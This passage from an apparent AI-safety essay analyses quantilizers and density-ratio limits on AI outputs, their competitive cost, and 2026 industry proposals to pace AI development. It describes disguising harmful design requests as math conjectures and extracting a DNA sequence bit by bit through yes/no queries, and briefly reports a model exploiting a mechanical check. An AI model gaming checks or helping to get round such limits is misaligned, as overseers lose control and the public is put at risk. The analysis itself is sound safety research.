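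Superhuman outputs are harder still, because the safe policy has probably never produced one, in which case the record would contain none to reweight. The system also estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of the new policy's outputs, and that sample may miss a rare output with a very large ratio.

### Taylor's targeted impact

Taylor's earlier idea, *targeted impact*, was meant to get more out of a quantilizer without a matching increase in risk. According to MIRI's summary, the developer specifies a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have a low impact, but doesn't require a low impact overall.

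In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn doubts that this approach escapes the trade-off between power and danger. It leads to a condition that looks identical to the one for an ordinary quantilizer, so it seems to produce the same algorithm. He can't see where the improvement comes from, though he says he is probably missing something.

One possible answer is to keep the same algorithm and accept a weaker guarantee. Suppose people planning bridge maintenance endanger the public once in 10^12 attempts and waste the paint budget once in 1,000. A quantilizer with C = 10^6 endangers the public at most once in a million attempts, but it could waste the paint budget every time. A developer who cares only about public safety can accept this guarantee.

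On this reading, Jermyn is right that the trade-off is unavoidable, since C still multiplies the risk to the public. The gain comes from giving up protection against losses the developer can tolerate. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that the guarantee depends on hidden losses having an upper limit. Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist, though they are easier to find for a paint budget than for advice that anyone in the world can read.

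### Which requests qualify

Somebody has to decide which tasks get a higher C. A rule that raises C for proofs but not for medical advice, for example, brings back the judgement about harm that the density-ratio bound made unnecessary.

People who want a high C for a harmful purpose can also disguise their requests as math problems. Many design problems can be written this way, such as "prove that there is a DNA sequence with the following properties". The simplest proof is often an example of such a sequence, so a system that publishes its proofs would reveal it.

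Reporting only the verdict doesn't solve this if users can ask many questions. A user could ask whether a suitable sequence exists whose first letter is A or C, then narrow down that letter, and then move on to the next. Each letter takes two questions, so 200 true answers of "proved" or "disproved", each containing at most one bit, would reveal a sequence of 100 letters.

The developer could reduce the risk by accepting only conjectures that mathematicians have already published and limiting the number of questions on each subject. Both rules would exclude a lot of legitimate work.

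### Adding up the exceptions

Even careful exceptions weaken the overall guarantee. Across many outputs, the expected number of harmful ones is at most the sum of their individual harm bounds, and so is the probability that at least one is harmful. The table uses p(H) = 10^−8 for every output.

| Outputs | C for each | Harm bound for each | Summed harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 ordinary answers | 10 | 10^−7 | 0.1 |
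| 100 difficult tasks | 10^4 | 10^−4 | 0.01 |
| 1 superhuman attempt with no other check | 10^9 | 10 (no limit) | 10 (no limit) |
| 1 superhuman attempt, with a check that misses one in five million | 5 × 10^11 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The bounds for a million ordinary answers add up to 0.1, but the bound for a single unchecked output at C = 10^9 is vacuous. That output is also unlikely to succeed, because at p(S) = 10^−12 the capability ceiling limits its chance of success to one in 1,000.

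To keep the total at 0.1, the values of C for all the outputs can add up to at most 10^7. Using all of that on one output would be more than enough for a task at which one person in a million succeeds, but it would allow success at the superhuman task only once in 100,000 attempts. This limit therefore leaves room for occasional difficult work, but superhuman work has to rely on a separate check.

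The sum covers only harm that a single output does by itself. A harmful program spread over many outputs, as in Taylor's share trader example, could stay within the limit on every line of the table.

The same calculation should include mistakes about which requests qualify. Suppose the system wrongly applies C = 10^9 to one in 10,000 of the million ordinary requests. That leaves 100 outputs with no guarantee, and the limit on the expected number of harmful outputs rises from 0.1 to about 100. To keep that increase to 0.1, the system could misjudge at most one request in ten million.

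## Whether developers could afford the limit

A limit on what an AI may write protects nobody if developers won't use it, and there is a simple argument that they won't:

1. Much of the value of advanced AI will come from work that people can't do.
2. An AI that obeys a strict density-ratio bound can't do that work either.
3. A rival's AI without the limit can.
4. Developers will therefore drop the limit, or lose to those who never adopted it.

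The capability ceiling supports the claim about bounded systems, except where a developer can find a better reference or check the output another way. The rest of the argument is about markets and politics, where the evidence is mixed.

### Two kinds of cost

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness that a safe design can lack. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead would keep some of that lead if it used the design's training process. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished AI can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger asks for both because building nothing is quite safe but no more acceptable than building something dangerous.

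A quantilizer looks expensive because drawing from the best fraction q of the reference by sampling takes about 1/q drafts. Each extra bit the limit allows therefore doubles the cost. If a draft costs one cent, an answer costs about $10 at 10 bits, $10,000 at 20 bits, and $5 billion at the 38.9 bits for the superhuman task. For this reason, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizers probably can't compete with larger models trained for longer.

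Strictly, this is a cost of using the AI, whereas Hubinger's term covers the cost of making it. Developers can move much of this cost into training. Suppose a trained model succeeds at the ordinary task 90% of the time by writing each successful text 900 times as often as people do. It already stays within a bound of C = 900, so a filter would reject none of its drafts, and enforcing the limit would require little more than computing a second probability for each one.

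Engineering can make drafts cheaper, but it can't raise the limit on what AI can achieve. The more serious threat is therefore to performance competitiveness, and its size depends on how much of the work people want from AI is beyond what they can do themselves.

### How much of the value lies beyond people

According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, and more capable AI makes the work more valuable. The ceiling hardly affects the value of low prices. Employers rarely pay for work at which their staff almost always fail, so p(S) is high for most existing jobs. If a programmer completes a task half the time, C = 2 allows an AI to complete it every time.

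A large gain in reliability can fit within a small budget. Suppose a job has 500 steps, a mistake in any step ruins it, and a person gets each step right 99% of the time. The person finishes the job 0.7% of the time. An AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes it 61% of the time. This 92-fold increase uses about 6.5 bits of the budget. The developer would still have to keep differences in style from using up the rest.

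In software security, speed and price can matter a lot even without new ideas. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, includes a comment by the computer scientist Dawn Song that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Human specialists already do this, but she is concerned that AI could allow attacks at a much larger scale. AI research is similar, at least at first. The statement reports that leading companies believe they may be close to automating it, and the automated systems would begin by doing more of the work that the companies' researchers already do.

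Mathematics is the clearest case of value beyond human ability. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company gave its models open problems for more than a year, and that after an upgrade a model began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could see a similar run of results as soon as 2027, because people have often overlooked simple ideas in the field for years. But he attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The mathematical results show that the ability exists, but not what share of customers' spending depends on it.

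OpenAI's figures also suggest that a strict limit relative to a base model could have prevented much of the company's recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the base model stage and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens.

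If he is right, most of that progress came from moving away from the base model. Researchers still dispute whether reward training teaches new solutions or mainly makes rare ones common, and how much of the progress a 10-bit budget would have blocked depends on the answer.

### Fast work and better ideas

Carey distinguished *speed superintelligence*, which reasons as people do but much faster, from *quality superintelligence*, which reasons better. He thought that safe imitation of human reasoning could basically provide only speed. A density-ratio bound with a small C would similarly limit an AI mostly to speed.

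Speed may be enough when people can divide a hard problem into steps and judge each step separately. The proof in the earlier example has ten decisive choices, each of which one mathematician in 1,000 would make. With C = 10, an AI makes the right choice up to 1% of the time, so mathematicians would need to read about 100 drafts to find it. They could then give the AI that step and ask for the next, and finish after about 1,000 drafts. If people do serious harm once in 100 million attempts at every stage, the total chance of serious harm across all the drafts is at most one in 10,000. No single person would write the finished proof, but people have examined and chosen each decisive step.

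Speed helps much less if nobody can judge the work until it is complete. With p(S) = 10^−12 and C = 1,000, an AI needs about 4.6 billion attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. At one cent each, the attempts would cost $46 million, which a large company could afford. But the attempts' harm bounds would add up to 46,000, which guarantees nothing. A smaller C doesn't help, because the AI then needs proportionally more attempts.

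Whether a bounded system is good enough therefore depends partly on how people organise the work. A research group that can reliably recognise partial progress loses far less from the limit than a customer who wants a finished answer from a single request.

### An agent that keeps up with its mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that pursues reward freely in familiar situations and gives control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI, in unfamiliar ones. This design has a similar aim to a density-ratio bound but doesn't impose one, and the paper proves a result about how well the agent performs.

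The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number. The agent considers every theory of its environment that a computer program can express. While events stay familiar, it grows more confident that good rewards will continue. After something new happens, it can't dismiss theories in which every later reward is −L. If L is one million, a probability of about two in a million for such a theory is enough to lower the agent's expected reward from 1 to −1, at which point a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn what they know without running dangerous experiments.

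The capability theorem limits how often the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's. Over the first T steps, the number of such steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. T^(2/3) is 1% of a million steps and 0.1% of a billion. The agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time, while asking for help less and less often. A developer could appoint several specialists as mentors, and the agent would learn to compete with whichever was best in each situation.

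The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K + c) for some constant c, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. If L is 1,000 times that threshold, mentors must cause the event 36 times before the agent can. After that, the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent causes the event, whereas a density-ratio bound would still limit it to a multiple of the mentors' rate. Golden Handcuffs could therefore make a mentor's occasional brilliant technique routine, and a mentor's occasional mistake too.

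The theorem guarantees performance at least as good as the best mentor's, which isn't enough to answer the objection. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't reach outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond its mentors' ability. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

The caution could also make an AI stop for help very often. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to exclude it, and the theorem's upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers rises in proportion to L. The bound is about seven billion handovers when L is one million, the planning horizon is about 100 steps and the environment takes 100 bits to describe. This is a worst case, and a practical version might need far fewer. But the agent in the theorem cannot be computed,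 so nobody has measured how often a working version would stop for help.

### Reward training without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models used a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open system that trains models to reason and omits this penalty.

DAPO is based on an earlier method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. According to *BFS-PO* (2026), GRPO also penalizes the model in proportion to its KL divergence from a frozen reference, usually the model as it was before reward training. DAPO drops this penalty. Its paper says the restriction is "not necessary" because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from where it started.

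A model's tendency to move far from its reference explains why the penalty hinders training, but it is also why someone relying on a harm guarantee would want a limit. DAPO removed one danger that the penalty guards against, which is that the AI could learn to exploit a reward model's errors. It instead rewards answers that match a known correct answer. That suits mathematics exercises, although a model can also learn to exploit a mechanical check, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did.

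Other researchers have also left the penalty out. *UloRL* (2025) does so when training models to write very long outputs, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its standard method. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) switches the penalty off in its experiments, in both the reward and the quantity that training minimises. The practice has also spread beyond mathematics. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) says DAPO's rationale is that divergence from the initial model is acceptable in this kind of training.

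These methods still limit the speed of change. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, training stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.28 times its value under a recent version of the model. But the recent version keeps changing, so the increases compound. A token that starts with a probability of one in 1,000 could become nearly certain after 28 rounds.

Research papers are limited evidence of what the largest companies do, and ProRL kept a form of KL penalty. But if researchers drop a limit as weak as the KL penalty when it becomes inconvenient, developers probably won't keep a strict one unless they have a reason other than its effect on performance.

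### Would rivals accept the same limit?

If every developer had to obey the same limit, none would fall behind by obeying it. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant sacrifices. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had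 shared safety standards.

Agreeing in principle was easier than acting on the agreement. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

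The proposals became more specific in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, even though this helped competitors. He proposed common limits, based partly on that measure, which developers would not cross until they could monitor AI better. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date.

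Amodei (2026) followed on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under the proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one. Regulators could also stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds until safety improved to match. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

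Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The difference between 14 days alone and 60 to 90 days for everyone is what we would expect if the competitiveness objection is right. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't see a short delay as a disaster.

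In early December, White House officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

This evidence supports the idea that rivals would accept a delay more than the idea that they would accept a permanent limit. A company that waits six weeks still gets its more capable model, but a company under a density-ratio bound goes without superhuman work for as long as the bound applies. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator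 Bernie Sanders would go beyond a delay and ban AI too powerful for people to control. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

Some critics doubt that a company can both lead the AI race and slow it down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading also encourages others to build superintelligence faster.

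A shared limit also needs a measure that rivals can't dispute. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI, which makes its score per token look better. Suppose one company's model reads a passage as 100 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.90, and another's reads it as 130 tokens with an average of 0.69. Lower scores mean better predictions, and the second model's score is in the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects new capabilities. But the totals for the passage are 90 and 89.7, so the two models predict it almost equally well.

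A density-ratio bound on whole outputs largely avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of complete texts. It would also apply to the finished system, while Pachocki's measure covers only the first stage of training. But rival companies would have to agree on a reference model, and inspectors would need access to each company's probabilities. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and they could check whether a company stays within the bound.

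### Using the limit where failure costs most

A developer could apply the limit only in fields where a failure would be catastrophic. It would then give up superhuman work only in those fields, and customers there may care more about safety. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that people could judge AI the way they judge airlines, by whether the planes are on time and haven't crashed.

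Suppose an unbounded AI has a one in a million chance of causing a $10 billion accident on each task, and a bounded one has at most a one in ten million chance. The limit saves at least $9,000 per task in expected damage, so it is worth having even if the bounded AI's work is worth up to $9,000 less per task. But if the developer would pay only 5% of the damage, its own saving is $450. It would have reason to drop the limit whenever the unbounded AI's work earned it more than $450 extra per task, even though everyone else would be worse off. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposals would leave companies open to civil lawsuits. Greater liability would give developers more reason to keep the limit.

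Amodei's waiting period would limit a single dangerous use, since it would restrict a new model's help with its successors but still allow safety work. Choosing which fields to limit this way is hard because some of the most dangerous are also among the most valuable. In biology, for example, a discovery that people would almost never make could be a cure or a weapon, and a strict bound would make both rare.

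### Protection from other people's AI

Even a developer that can tolerate the limit may have to deal with others who reject it. Taylor asked how an organisation could use a conservative system, such as a quantilizer, to reduce the danger from others, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. She wanted to know what abilities this would require, so that researchers could judge whether a conservative system could have them.

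Carey later wrote that a task would suit a quantilizer only if doing somewhat better than a person was enough, and only if the people setting the task expressed everything important in the score or in their own behaviour. He thought it was an open question whether any realistic task with a large enough effect on the world would meet both conditions.

A bounded AI could do much of the routine work in computer security. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. In work on that scale, thoroughness can matter more than originality, and engineers can test each repair separately.

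An AI kept close to human text would do much worse at anticipating an attack that people would think of only once in a trillion attempts. But defenders might not need to anticipate a cyberattack, because disconnecting a computer or restoring a backup can stop an attack that nobody understands. They can't undo the release of a new pathogen this way, so they may need superhuman work in advance, or an agreement that keeps others from building the AI that could design it.
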